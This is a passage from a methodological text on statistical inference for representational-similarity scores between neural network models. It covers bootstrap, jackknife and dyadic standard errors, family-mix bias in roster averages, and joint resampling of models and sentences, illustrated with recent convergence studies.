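$$\frac{\sigma_L^2}{12}+\frac{\sigma_V^2}{17}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{204}$$

with σ_L² for the language models' effects and σ_V² for those of the vision models. Adding more vision models would leave the first term unchanged.

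Tieman and Markou checked their bootstrap with 300 simulated data sets in which the true association was zero and single models accounted for as much of the variance as in the real data. The interval wrongly excluded zero in nine of them (3.0 per cent), against a nominal 5 per cent. Nine errors are too few to tell whether the method is cautious or accurate. The check applies to sets of about 38 models, so it doesn't show how well the method works for much smaller ones.

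### Leaving out one model at a time

The delete-one-model jackknife is a simpler alternative with no random draws.

1. Compute the statistic on the full roster.
2. Remove model 1 and all its pairs, and recompute the statistic.
3. Put model 1 back and do the same for each of the other models. This gives M values, $t_1$ to $t_M$, with average $\bar{t}$.
4. Calculate the standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{M-1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(t_i-\bar{t})^2}$$

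Under the additive model, the expected square of this standard error for an average is 4σ_a²/M + 4σ_e²/[M(M − 2)]. The first term is exactly right and the second is about twice as large as it should be, so the jackknife is also slightly cautious. This agrees with a general theorem in *On the Theoretical Properties of the Network Jackknife* (2020) that jackknife variance estimates tend to be too high. The M jackknife values also show whether the result depends on one particular model. In Tieman and Markou's study, the jackknife and bootstrap intervals had similar widths on every benchmark, with ratios between 0.89 and 1.02.

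For regressions on pairs, Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, provide a formula that requires no resampling. In the simplest case, an average over P pairs, let r be the difference between a pair's score and the average. The estimate is

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{P^2}\Big(\sum_{d} r_d^2+\sum_{d}\sum_{d'\text{ sharing a model with }d} r_d\,r_{d'}\Big)$$

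The first sum is the one used for independent pairs. The second adds the products for all pairs that share a model, and it is large if a model's scores tend to be all high or all low. Fogliato and colleagues prove that, for an average, the result equals a version of the jackknife that subtracts the excess pair variance.

The formula's weakness is that it gives values that are too low for small rosters. If all models come independently from one population, the expected value is the true variance multiplied by

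$$\frac{(M-2)(M-3)}{M(M-1)}$$

The estimate is therefore 8 per cent too low with 50 models, 24 per cent too low with 16 and 70 per cent too low with five. Dividing the estimate by this factor removes the bias for averages. In simulations with the same additive structure, Aronow and colleagues found their standard errors reliable with roughly 50 to 100 units.

They also reanalysed a well-known study of military disputes between states, which had nearly 40,000 yearly observations of 1,178 pairs of countries. The original analysis allowed for dependence between observations of the same pair in different years, but not between pairs that share a country. Allowing for both kinds of dependence made the standard errors up to 1.8 times as large as allowing for the first alone, and one of the eight predictors, shared membership of international organisations, was no longer significant.

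All these methods assume that pairs without a common member are independent. Aronow and colleagues warn that standard errors will be too small if an influence on one unit reaches another through a third. Language models can violate the assumption in the same way, for instance when several are trained on the outputs of one older model or belong to the same family.

### When the claim is about the tested models only

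An interval for the choice of models is sometimes unnecessary. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, give the example of data on all 50 American states. If a researcher asks how an average differs between two groups of states in a given year, the data contain the exact answer, and the standard error should be zero. They recommend deciding which quantity is of interest before choosing a method of inference.

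For a roster of 16 models, the average similarity of those 16 on the chosen inputs is likewise a known number. A company that uses only these models and wants to know how similar they are needs no model-level bootstrap, although the choice of inputs remains a source of uncertainty. In an intermediate case, only 20 models of some kind exist and a study includes 16 of them, chosen at random. The standard error of 0.051 in the worked example would then fall to about 0.023, because only four models are unmeasured.

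This exemption seldom covers claims of convergence, which usually extend to models that nobody has built yet. If the claim is also that capability causes the similarity, uncertainty remains even with data on every existing model. Abadie and colleagues explain that this is because a causal effect depends on what would have happened to the same units under different conditions, which nobody observes.

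A model-level interval supports a wider claim only if the roster could also be a random sample from a wider population of models. Parikh describes the 105 models as an availability sample, the models that one commercial service happened to offer. Tieman and Markou obtained 29 of their 38 models through the same service. A bootstrap treats such a roster as a random sample and can't show which kinds of model are missing.

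### Rosters of five or six models

Resampling is unreliable with very few models. Ignoring the order of the draws, five models can produce only 126 different resamples and six only 462. A resample of five contains on average 3.4 different models. In nearly 10 per cent of cases it contains only two, and every pair in it is then a copy of the same score. Since a 95 per cent interval cuts off 2.5 per cent of the results at each end, its limits can depend heavily on one or two pairs.

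*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) shows that the bootstrap standard error of an ordinary mean is also too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which is 11 per cent too small for five observations. For the smallest samples, it suggests that making additional assumptions may be better than using the bootstrap.

For pair scores, one such assumption is that the model effects follow a normal distribution. With five models, the jackknife standard error then needs a multiplier of about 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, because the standard error is itself very uncertain. With the variances of the worked example and an average score of 0.50, the interval would run from about 0.24 to 0.76, so readers could learn little from it about models in general. A study of five models can be more useful to readers if it prints all ten pair scores and the five averages that result from leaving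 out each model in turn.

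## Averages over model rosters of different size and make-up

Resampling whole models treats them as independent draws, but models from the same family are not independent. They also tend to agree more with each other than with models from other families, so the mix of families in a roster affects both the average agreement and its uncertainty. This problem is most serious when a study compares the averages of several rosters.

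### A ranking of language, vision and point clouds

In *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared 58 models: 29 language models, 22 vision models and seven that process point clouds (sets of points in space that outline an object). They argue that models of every kind approach the structure of language as they become more powerful.

Their main evidence comes from cycle-kNN, a measure related to mutual kNN whose score can change when the two models are swapped. It finds an item's ten nearest neighbours in model Y, then the ten nearest neighbours of each of these in model X. The item passes if it appears in this second set, and the score is the share of items that pass. On 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images, the score averaged 0.577 when the first step used the language model and 0.566 when the first step used the vision model. The difference had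 the same sign in 530 of 638 pairs.

The difference was no larger for large models than for small ones, so it isn't evidence of convergence, though Zhang and colleagues interpret it as vision models moving towards language. In their synthetic tests, making one set of vectors more compact was also enough to produce such a difference.

Their second argument is based on average agreement within each kind of model. Language models agree with each other most, which they take as a sign that these models are closest to the common endpoint. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

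| Kind of model | Models | Pairs | Average CKA | Standard error if pairs were independent | Standard error if all variation came from model effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 29 | 406 | 0.904 ± 0.055 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Vision | 22 | 231 | 0.857 ± 0.051 | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| Point cloud | 7 | 21 | 0.440 ± 0.324 | 0.071 | 0.20 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over pairs, not standard errors of the mean. Zhang and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the ranking, but their test treats pairs as independent. If model effects account for all the variation, language leads vision by only about two standard errors. With seven models, a 95 per cent interval for point-cloud models in general would cover nearly the whole 0 to 1 scale.

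The low average across the study's seven models is better supported. One model, PointGPT-L, agrees much less with language and vision models than the other six do, and it appears in six of the 21 pairs. But even if those six pairs all scored zero, the other 15 would average only 0.62.

Zhang and colleagues don't state which inputs the averages in the table come from. They used the Wikipedia pairs to compare vision with language, and 1,024 objects from 34 categories, each with a short description, for comparisons with point clouds. If the language models were given Wikipedia captions and the point-cloud models were given the objects, the ranking reflects differences in inputs as well as in models. They also describe the language vectors as the last token's in one place and as averages over tokens in another. Their average mutual kNN between vision and language models is 0.385, whereas the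 highest score in the 2024 study, which also used ten neighbours and 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, was about 0.16.

### How the roster sets the average

In three hypothetical rosters of 16 models each, any two models from the same family have an agreement score of 0.9, and any two from different families have a score of 0.5.

| Roster | Same-family pairs | Cross-family pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
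| 16 families of one | 0 | 120 | 0.50 |
| 4 families of four | 24 | 96 | 0.58 |
| 2 families of eight | 56 | 64 | 0.69 |

With M models in equal families of m, the share of same-family pairs is (m − 1)/(M − 1), and the average is 0.5 plus 0.4 times that share. The average therefore rises as models are added to each family, even if the number of families stays the same. With four families, it is 0.56 for two models per family, 0.58 for four, and nearly 0.60 for very many.

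A change in the mix of model families can also look like convergence. If a study's small models come from four families and its large ones from two, average agreement can rise from 0.58 to 0.69 even if large models agree no better than small ones within families or across them.

In the Wittgensteinian study, this effect is small. If each named series counts as a family, same-family pairs make up 82 of the 406 language pairs (20 per cent), 40 of the 231 vision pairs (17 per cent) and four of the 21 point-cloud pairs (19 per cent). These shares are too similar to produce the ranking. The language share rises to 35 per cent if Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two generations from one developer, count as a single family. Even if all of those same-family pairs scored 1, the remaining language pairs would average 0.85, about the same as vision and far above point clouds.

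The rosters differ more in how the models were trained. All 29 language models learned to predict the next token. The vision models include image classifiers, models that fill in masked images, models that learn from images without labels, and models that match images with text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy) cites evidence that models with similar training objectives agree more, and suggests that this is because different objectives weight an object's attributes differently. A fairer test would compare the language models with vision models that share one objective.

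Language models also tend to have wider vectors, which inflates uncorrected CKA. Width is probably not the whole explanation, because mutual kNN gives the same order (0.562, 0.502 and 0.248) and isn't inflated by width.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low agreement among point-cloud models to the variety of designs in a young field. That seems plausible, but it explains the low agreement by which models are on the roster, so it gives no reason to think that point-cloud models are further from a common endpoint than language models are.

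### Measured gaps between and within families

The 0.9 and 0.5 in the example are invented. Measured gaps vary widely.

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older measure that is unaffected by invertible linear maps. For raw activations, pairs of language models averaged 0.627 within families and 0.480 across them. For another description of the same models, the averages were much closer, at 0.677 and 0.639. Base models and their instruction-tuned versions were especially similar. The roster is not balanced by family, and the paper presents the averages as descriptive.

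*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) used RSA to compare how six instruction-tuned models arrange emotions. Its same-family comparison rests on one pair, two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, which scored 0.919. That pair belongs to a group of seven pairs that averaged 0.838, so the other six averaged about 0.82. The five pairs that include a small Gemma model averaged only 0.575. In this roster, one unusual model therefore changes the scores more than family membership does.

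*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared 23 language models from eight families and likewise found higher CKA within families and lower CKA for Gemma. It counts 276 pairs, but 23 models form only 253 distinct pairs. The other 23 are apparently models paired with themselves, which always score 1. If the distinct pairs averaged 0.50, including the self-pairs would raise the average to 0.54.

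*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* avoids the issue by leaving out same-family pairs. Its 23 language models come from five families and form 253 pairs, of which it uses the 207 that combine two families. For each of 1,456 words, it calculates the direction inside each model that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, and compares how the models arrange these directions. In late layers, debiased CKA averaged 0.78, so agreement across families can be high, at least for single words.

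In the same study, cutting off extreme activation values raised the cross-family average from 0.76 to 0.88. This increase from preprocessing is more than twice the gap between language and vision in the Wittgensteinian study.

### Family effects and random seeds

Even if an average leaves out same-family pairs, families affect its uncertainty. A developer's choice of training data, for example, may raise or lower the scores of all its models with everyone else's. To allow for this, we can add a family effect b to the pair model:

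$$x_{ij}=\mu+b_{f(i)}+b_{f(j)}+a_i+a_j+e_{ij}$$

Here f(i) is the family of model i. If family f has $m_f$ of the M models, its effect has the weight $2m_f/M$ in the average over all pairs, and the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x})=4\sigma_b^2\sum_f\left(\frac{m_f}{M}\right)^2+\frac{4\sigma_a^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{M(M-1)/2}$$

With F families of equal size, the first term is 4σ_b²/F. It falls only when a study adds families.

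If all three effects have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error for 16 models is 0.071 when they come from 16 families, 0.112 when they come from four and 0.150 when they come from two. With four families, increasing the total number of models from 16 to 100 lowers the standard error only to 0.102.

For unequal families, dividing 1 by the sum in the first term gives the number of equal families that would have the same variance. By this measure, the Wittgensteinian study's 29 language models are equivalent to 4.4 equal families, its 22 vision models to 4.7 and its seven point-cloud models to 3.3. These numbers are fairly similar, even though the largest roster has about four times as many models as the smallest. If Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 count as one family, the language models are equivalent to only 2.7 families.

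Runs that differ only in their random seed are the extreme case of related models. They share a recipe, meaning the design, data and training method, but the seed changes the network's starting weights and often the order of its training data. Suppose a model's effect consists of a recipe part and a seed part, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.03. Ignoring pair effects, four recipes with one run each give a standard error of 0.104. Ten runs of each recipe lower it only to 0.100, because the extra runs reduce the uncertainty due to seeds but provide no information about other recipes.

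Repeated training runs of the same recipe show how well two models agree when they differ only in their random seed. This agreement is a practical upper reference for scores between models trained with different recipes. It can be measured with MultiBERTs and PolyPythias, two collections of language models trained repeatedly with different seeds.

The reference can be well below a perfect score. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* reports that early studies of seeds found that single neurons rarely match one to one, while groups of neurons span shared subspaces. In a more recent example, McCann's copies of Pythia-70m had only partly correlated features. If two recipes agree about as well as two seeds of either one, there is little evidence that the recipes differ in what the measure captures.

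### Recurring dimensions in 162 vision models

An average over pairs gives one number for a whole roster and doesn't show what the models share. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) examined how consistently each dimension of one model reappears in the others.

They ran 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of everyday objects, 12 from each of 1,854 categories. For each model, they built a table of similarities between photographs and decomposed it into 50 dimensions, with every photograph having a weight of zero or more on each dimension. One dimension might have high weights for animals, another for food and another for red things. They then matched the dimensions of every pair of models one to one to maximize the total similarity. A dimension's universality is its average similarity to its matches in the other 161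 models, corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs.

The 8,100 universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated decompositions of the same model reached a median of 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions are well short of the practical maximum. Human raters found no interpretable theme in 78 per cent of the dimensions with low universality, compared with 4 per cent of those with high universality. Universal dimensions mostly group photographs by the kind of object. Dimensions specific to one model contribute about as much to its table of similarities as universal ones do, so a single CKA score would mix the two.

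Universality under this method still depends on the roster because it is an average over models. The roster includes 25 networks with the same design and training images but different tasks, such as estimating depth or removing noise. A dimension that all 25 shared perfectly and no other model had would score 24/161, or 0.15, the same as a dimension with a weak match of 0.15 in each of the 161 other models. These 25 networks actually had low universality, with group averages between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the whole roster. A common design and common data therefore do not guarantee high agreement when the tasks differ.

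Mahner and colleagues tested in two ways whether their ranking of models by universality depends on the roster. The ranking hardly changed when they drew random samples of 32 models (correlation 0.97), but it changed more when they left out whole families (correlation 0.83). The second test is more demanding because a random sample keeps roughly the same mix of families as the full list. Both correlations describe the order of the models, and the level of universality could shift more.

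A model's universality had no reliable relation to its number of parameters (correlation 0.08) or its accuracy at classifying images (−0.04). This is evidence against the idea that agreement generally rises as models get larger or more capable, but it is not decisive, because each model's score compares it with the entire roster, including many small and specialised networks. Strong models could be growing more alike while still differing from weaker ones.

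### Correcting for the mix of families

The most direct remedy is to keep one model per family. In the example above, this brings the average to 0.50 for all three rosters. But this method discards most of the data, and the result may depend on which models remain. Researchers can reduce that dependence by choosing the models at random many times and averaging the results.

Another option is to report separate averages for same-family and cross-family pairs. This costs nothing and shows how large the gap is. But a large family can still dominate the cross-family average. To prevent this, researchers can first average the scores for each pair of families, and then average those results:

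$$\bar{x}_{\text{equal}}=\frac{2}{F(F-1)}\sum_{f<g}\bar{x}_{fg}$$

where $\bar{x}_{fg}$ is the average score between models of family f and models of family g. This equals the average over every possible choice of one model per family, so it removes the bias of the mix without discarding models. The language roster of the Wittgensteinian study, where 16 of the 29 models are Qwen models, shows how much the weighting changes.

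| Average | Scores averaged | Share involving a Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 406 | 81% |
| Cross-series pairs only | 324 | 83% |
| Equal weight for each pair of series | 10 | 70% |
| Equal weight, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as one family | 6 | 50% |

Leaving out one family at a time shows whether a result depends on a single developer. Suppose three of four families score 0.6 with each other and the fourth scores 0.3 with all of them. The equally weighted average is 0.45. It rises to 0.60 without the fourth family and falls to 0.40 without any one of the others. The jackknife formula for single models also works for families, and gives a standard error of 0.15 here. With only four families, the multiplier for a 95 per cent interval is 3.18, so the interval extends 0.48 on each side of the average.

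The best way to test whether agreement grows with model size is to compare larger and smaller models of the same family, because a changing mix of families can't explain a rise within one family. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* found that late-layer agreement rose within families by 0.05 for every tenfold increase in parameters. Most of the rise occurred below about a billion parameters, and agreement then levelled off.

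All these corrections require deciding what counts as a family. Two generations from one developer may differ in data and design, and models from different developers may share training text. When the boundary is unclear, as with Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, researchers can calculate the result with the models counted as one family and then as two, and report whether it changes.

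## Sixteen language models on controlled sentences

A set of models can mix training objectives as well as families, and the choice of sentences also affects the score. Wu and Khosla deliberately varied the sentences, comparing 16 language models on web text, groups of sentences that share one property, sentences with one altered property, and lists of invented words.

Eight of the 16 models are encoders, such as BERT and RoBERTa, which process a whole sentence at once. Most were trained to fill in masked words, and the rest were trained on related tasks. The other eight are decoders, which process text from left to right and predict the next token. Two of these are GPT-2 models, and six are more recent models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Of the 120 pairs, 28 combine two encoders, 28 combine two decoders, and 64 combine an encoder with a decoder,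 so their training objectives differ.

### Near and distant sentences

Ordinary RSA gives every distance the same weight, and most distances are between sentences that have little to do with each other. Mutual kNN looks only at near neighbours, but its scores are on a different scale. Neighbourhood-weighted RSA (NW-RSA) keeps the RSA scale and changes how much each pair of sentences counts:

$$\text{NW-RSA}=\frac{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}^2}}$$

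Here ũ and ṽ are the ranks of a sentence pair's distance in the two models, minus their weighted averages. In the simpler version, the weight W is 1 if either sentence is among the other's k nearest neighbours in at least one of the models, and 0 otherwise. If k covers all the sentences, the result is ordinary RSA.

Wu and Khosla used 10,000 sentences from each of two web collections. NW-RSA was near 0.10 with 50 neighbours and about 0.31 with 2,000, compared with about 0.53 over all distances. They conclude that the models agree on the broad layout of the sentences but much less on close neighbourhoods.

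However, two unrelated models would not score zero on this version. With a small k, about half of the selected pairs are close in model A and at a random distance in model B, and the rest are the reverse. Hardly any are far apart in both models, so a short distance in one tends to go with a longer one in the other. If neighbours always have the lowest ranks and the other ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the covariance is −1/16 and each variance is 5/48, so the score is −0.6. The baseline for real sentences is probably closer to zero, since even the nearest neighbours of an unusual sentence can be far away. Still, 0.10 may be much further above chance than it looks, but Wu and Khosla report no score for shuffled sentences.

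Their second version avoids this problem. Its weights fall off gradually with distance:

$$W_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^A_{ij}}{2\tau}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^B_{ij}}{2\tau}\right)$$

Each factor depends on only one model, so unrelated models score zero on average at any setting of τ. This version also gave lower agreement among near sentences, so it is the better evidence for a gap. Part of the gap could still come from the narrower range of distances, because a given amount of disagreement about each distance lowers a correlation more when the distances are nearly equal.

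### Groups with one property in common

Sentences can also be grouped by a property they share, without using any model's distances. For each of five properties, Wu and Khosla had a language model write 150 starting sentences, then 50 new versions of each that keep the property and vary the rest. They computed RSA on the 50 versions in each group and averaged the results over the groups.

| What the 50 sentences share | Average RSA |
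|---|---|
| Task or correct answer | 0.52 |
| Meaning | 0.50 |
| Discourse context | 0.46 |
| Relations, with different people or things | 0.44 |
| Grammatical form | 0.33 |
| Nothing in particular (the starting sentences) | 0.48 |

Four of the five values are close to the 0.48 for unrelated sentences, so the models don't agree merely because they can tell one topic from another. The exception is the group of sentences that share a grammatical form but differ in words and meaning. If differences in content were enough for high agreement, this group should have high agreement too. Its low score suggests that models agree partly because they respond similarly to differences in form. The result holds at every layer depth and with two other measures, Procrustes alignment and unrestricted linear maps.

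The texts could contribute to the low score. This group was by far the hardest to write, and it accounts for 16,048 of the 29,780 sentences that the automatic checks are known to have rejected. The sentences that passed may be unusual in other ways.

### Changing the sentence in one model

High agreement on ordinary sentences doesn't show which of their properties the models agree about. Counterfactual RSA (CF-RSA) tests one property at a time by altering the input of only one model. Model A's distances come from the original sentences. For model B, each distance runs from an original sentence to the altered version of another:

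$$D^{B,g}_{ij}=d\big(f_B(x_i),\,f_B(g(x_j))\big),\qquad i\neq j$$

where g is the alteration. The score is the rank correlation between the two tables, and the drop from ordinary RSA shows how sensitive the agreement is to the change.

Wu and Khosla tested changes to event roles, logical scope, sentence structure and the order of events, with 750 sentence pairs for each. Changing event roles turns "The president advised the doctor" into "The doctor advised the president". Changing logical scope turns a sentence about nobody riding a bicycle into one about a person riding it. RSA fell from 0.43 to 0.18 when they changed logical scope, but hardly moved for the other three.

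A drop can occur even when the models agree about the property. For example, suppose two identical models are given four sentences, two about a dog and two about a car, with one of each pair negated, and that negation moves a sentence twice as far as a change of topic does, in a perpendicular direction. Ordinary RSA is 1 because the models are identical. If the alteration adds or removes the negation, pairs that used to match in negation no longer do, and CF-RSA is −0.5. The large drop for logical scope therefore suggests that negation affects the distances strongly, and in a similar way in many of the models.

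It is less clear whether the models respond to the logic or to the words. Changing "nobody" to "a person" replaces a distinctive word, whereas swapping the president and the doctor replaces none. Wu and Khosla point out that the effect of logical scope is smallest in the first layer and grows towards the middle of the network, which is evidence that the models respond to more than single words. They also acknowledge that each alteration may change several properties at once.

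The near absence of change for event roles is also limited evidence about how the models represent those roles. The swapped sentence contains the same words, and its vector is an average over tokens, so it probably stays close to the original compared with the other 749 sentences. The order of the distances then hardly changes, even if both models correctly represent who advised whom. Wu and Khosla interpret agreement on these sentences as resting largely on shared words.

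Randomizing word order reduced agreement between models much more than paraphrasing did. RSA fell from 0.47 to 0.44 when one of the two models was given a paraphrase, and to 0.22 when the words were in random order.

### Lists of invented words

In a further test, Wu and Khosla gave both models the same input and removed meaning and sentence structure separately. They started from 750 human-written sentences. Word lists keep a sentence's meaningful words in random order. "Jabberwocky" sentences keep the grammar but replace the content words with invented ones, and nonword lists contain only invented words.

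| Input to both models | Average RSA |
|---|---|
| Sentences with one invented word | about 0.48 |
| Word lists | 0.38 |
| Jabberwocky sentences | 0.34 |
| Nonword lists | 0.31 |

Agreement was highest for natural sentences, but nonword lists, which have neither meaning nor grammar, still reached an RSA of 0.31. The invented words match the length and letter patterns of the words they replace, and longer sentences produce longer lists. The agreement on nonword lists could therefore come from representations that reflect only list length or similar word fragments, so an RSA of 0.31 on real sentences would be weak evidence of shared meaning.

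The 0.31 is also close to the 0.33 for sentences with the same grammatical form, but Wu and Khosla caution that scores from different experiments may not be comparable. Word lists, for example, scored 0.38 when both models received them, but 0.21 in the paraphrase experiment, where one model received the list and the other received the sentence. The lower score mostly reflects the mismatch between the two inputs.

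### Why other studies report higher agreement

Koepke and colleagues found an RSA of 0.94 to 0.98 among six language models on descriptions of similar photographs, about twice the average of 0.48 in Wu and Khosla's study. Part of the difference could come from which models were compared. Wu and Khosla's six recent models form only 15 of the 120 pairs. If those 15 pairs averaged 0.90, the other 105 would have to average just 0.42 to give the same overall average. The overall average is therefore compatible with very high agreement among recent models, but the study does not report scores by type of model.

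Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, also found closer alignment in small or homogeneous groups of models. They rotated the vectors of many models onto a common average and checked whether a sentence's vector in one model lay closest to that sentence's vector in another. For 12 decoders and 300 new sentences, the success rate ranged from 55 to 97 per cent depending on the model, compared with 0.3 per cent by chance. Decoders have a lot in common, but a success rate can't be converted into an RSA value.

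Recent models do not always agree closely, however. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, the lowest CKA between any two of 23 recent models on encyclopedia text was 0.106. Both models in that pair were Gemma 3 models, of different sizes, so even models from the same family can have low similarity. Averaging over all pairs of layers lowers the score, but the same pair still scored lowest, at 0.288, when each layer was compared with the best-matching layer in the other model.

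The choice of layer also matters in the 16-model study. Overall, RSA declined with depth for every group of sentences, and the main analyses use the second-to-last layer. Koepke and colleagues instead chose layers with high agreement, and they used descriptions by a single author rather than sentences from many sources. Researchers could measure how much each difference contributes by scoring the six recent models separately on the same sentences and at several depths.

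The error bars in Wu and Khosla's figures are standard errors over pairs, so they are too short for claims about other models. Wu and Khosla judge differences by whether the bars overlap, but resampling whole models and recomputing each difference would be a better test. The fall from 0.43 to 0.18 would probably remain under that test, but a smaller difference, such as 0.48 versus 0.46, might not.

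### Agreement for the same reasons

Two models can have similar distances for different reasons, for example if one responds to the verb and the other to the length of the sentence. Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, developed a comparison that identifies the reasons. They describe every sentence by 12 features, such as the type of relative clause and the verb. For two sentences i and j, the vector F lists how much they differ on each feature. The researchers then look for the weights that best predict a layer's distances:

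$$\hat D_{ij}=\sqrt{F_{ij}^{\top}\,W\,F_{ij}}$$

W is a matrix of weights for single features and their combinations, chosen to maximise the rank correlation with the actual distances. They measure a feature's importance by shuffling its differences and checking how far the correlation falls on new sentences. The importances of all features form the layer's "linguistic signature", and layers with similar signatures are considered similar.

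The comparison covers 43 models from ten families, all trained to predict the next token. They include transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks. Release date was the best predictor of similarity between models, followed by family. Size, depth and the amount of training text contributed less, and architecture contributed little. For example, a middle layer of Pythia-6.9B, a transformer, resembled a layer of the much smaller state-space model Mamba-790M because both respond strongly to the type of relative clause. The Pythia layer differed from a layer of Qwen3-4B, a transformer of similar size.

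This is evidence against the idea that size alone drives models towards one representation. It doesn't show which features of newer models matter, because many aspects of design and training data changed with release date. Ten families are also few for separating the effect of date from that of family. Jalouzot and colleagues excluded one Pythia model because its results didn't match those of neighbouring sizes. They suspected a faulty file or failed training and may be right, but excluding such models makes families look more uniform.

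All 7,700 sentences contain a relative clause and come from grammar rules, so the ranking of causes may not hold for ordinary text. The features predicted distances with a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle layers but only about 0.2 near the beginning and end. If other sentences behave similarly, agreement at the second-to-last layer may have little to do with grammar.

### Fifty million distances from 10,000 sentences

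In the web-text experiment, each model's table contains 49,995,000 distances, but they come from only 10,000 sentences, each of which appears in 9,999 distances. For the same reason as with pairs of models, the error from the choice of sentences shrinks with the number of sentences, not the number of distances.

More models do not reduce this error either, because every pair of models sees the same sentences. If the sample happens to contain many that all models treat alike, all 120 scores are too high together. With M models and N sentences, the variance of the average score is roughly

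$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar x)\approx\frac{4\sigma_a^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{M(M-1)/2}+\frac{\sigma_s^2}{N}$$

The first two terms are the variance due to models and pairs. The last term is the part of the sentence error that all pairs share, and it doesn't contain M. The table below keeps the model and pair effects at 0.1, as in the earlier worked example, and assumes a standard error of 0.03 from 150 sentences.

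| Sentences | Standard error, 16 models | 100 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.059 | 0.036 | 0.030 |
| 600 | 0.053 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0.004 |

With 16 models, increasing the number of sentences from 150 to 10,000 makes little difference. With 100 models it nearly halves the standard error.

Ignoring the choice of inputs can lead to wrong conclusions. Schütt and colleagues simulated brain studies in which two theories explained the responses to 1,000 images equally well, and each study used a smaller sample of those images. Tests that allowed only for differences between people should have found a difference between the theories in 5 per cent of cases, but the rate rose with the number of people and reached 60 per cent with 40. Adding people made the estimate for the sampled images more precise, so a chance difference caused by the choice of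 images looked like a real difference between the theories.

### Resampling models and sentences together

The remedy is to resample both the models and the sentences, adapting the procedure that Schütt and colleagues describe for people and images. It would work as follows.

1. Draw M models at random with replacement.
2. Draw N sentences at random with replacement, and use the same draw for every model.
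3. For each pair of different models, build the two distance tables for the drawn sentences by looking up the existing distances.
4. Leave out every distance between a sentence and its own copy.
5. Compute RSA for each pair and average the results, leaving out pairs that consist of a model and its own copy.
6. Repeat many times and take the spread of the averages.

Step 4 is needed because the distance between a sentence and its copy is zero in every model, so all models agree on it perfectly. In a resample of N sentences, one in N distances, on average, is between a sentence and its copy. For a group of 50 sentences, that is 2 per cent, enough to raise an RSA of 0.30 to about 0.34. With 10,000 sentences the effect is negligible.

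Neighbourhood measures need more care, because copies of a sentence also take up places in other sentences' neighbour lists. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026), which matched brain responses to 515 images across eight people, avoids this by resampling only the query images and leaving the set of possible matches unchanged. It drew the queries with replacement and used the same draw for all pairs of people. The 95 per cent interval for the share of correct first matches ran from 0.808 to 0.835.

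That interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of images. When the researchers left out one person at a time, the share varied between 0.803 and 0.849. By the jackknife formula, that range implies an interval of at least 0.07 on each side, about five times as wide as the one for images. With eight people and 515 images, adding people would have been more useful than adding images.

The joint bootstrap overstates the variance somewhat, through the same triple counting that Owen found for customers and films. Owen also reports a proof by the statistician Peter McCullagh that no bootstrap is exact for data of this kind. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that resampling both factors is nevertheless valid in large samples. For smaller ones, Schütt and colleagues run three bootstraps, one for each factor alone and one for both, and combine the variances:

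$$\hat\sigma^2=2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{models}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{sentences}}\right)-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

If the two single-factor estimates are 0.0026 and 0.0010 and the joint estimate is 0.0040, the corrected variance is 0.0032, and the standard error falls from 0.063 to 0.057. They always keep the corrected variance between the larger single-factor estimate and the joint one. In their simulations, the method was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 images. They designed it for scores that each belong to one person, so for pairs of models it would not remove the excess from pair effects, which is small if the models differ a lot.

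Sentences that came from the same starting sentence have to stay together in the resampling. In Wu and Khosla's study, each starting sentence produced a group of 50, so the unit to resample is the group. Each property has 7,500 sentences but only 150 groups. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) used the same approach with images, resampling 140 faces and keeping the upright and inverted versions of each face together.

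Resampling also can't correct a biased estimate. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) shows that bias is a serious problem for Procrustes-type distances when the vectors have many dimensions and there are few inputs.

### More sentences or more kinds of sentence

A bootstrap over web sentences describes what would happen with other web sentences. It can't describe what would happen with legal contracts or poems, because none are in the sample to be drawn. If a study uses K kinds of text and N sentences of each, the choice of texts contributes roughly

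$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{kind}}^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{sentence}}^2}{KN}$$

to the variance. More sentences of the same kinds reduce only the second term.

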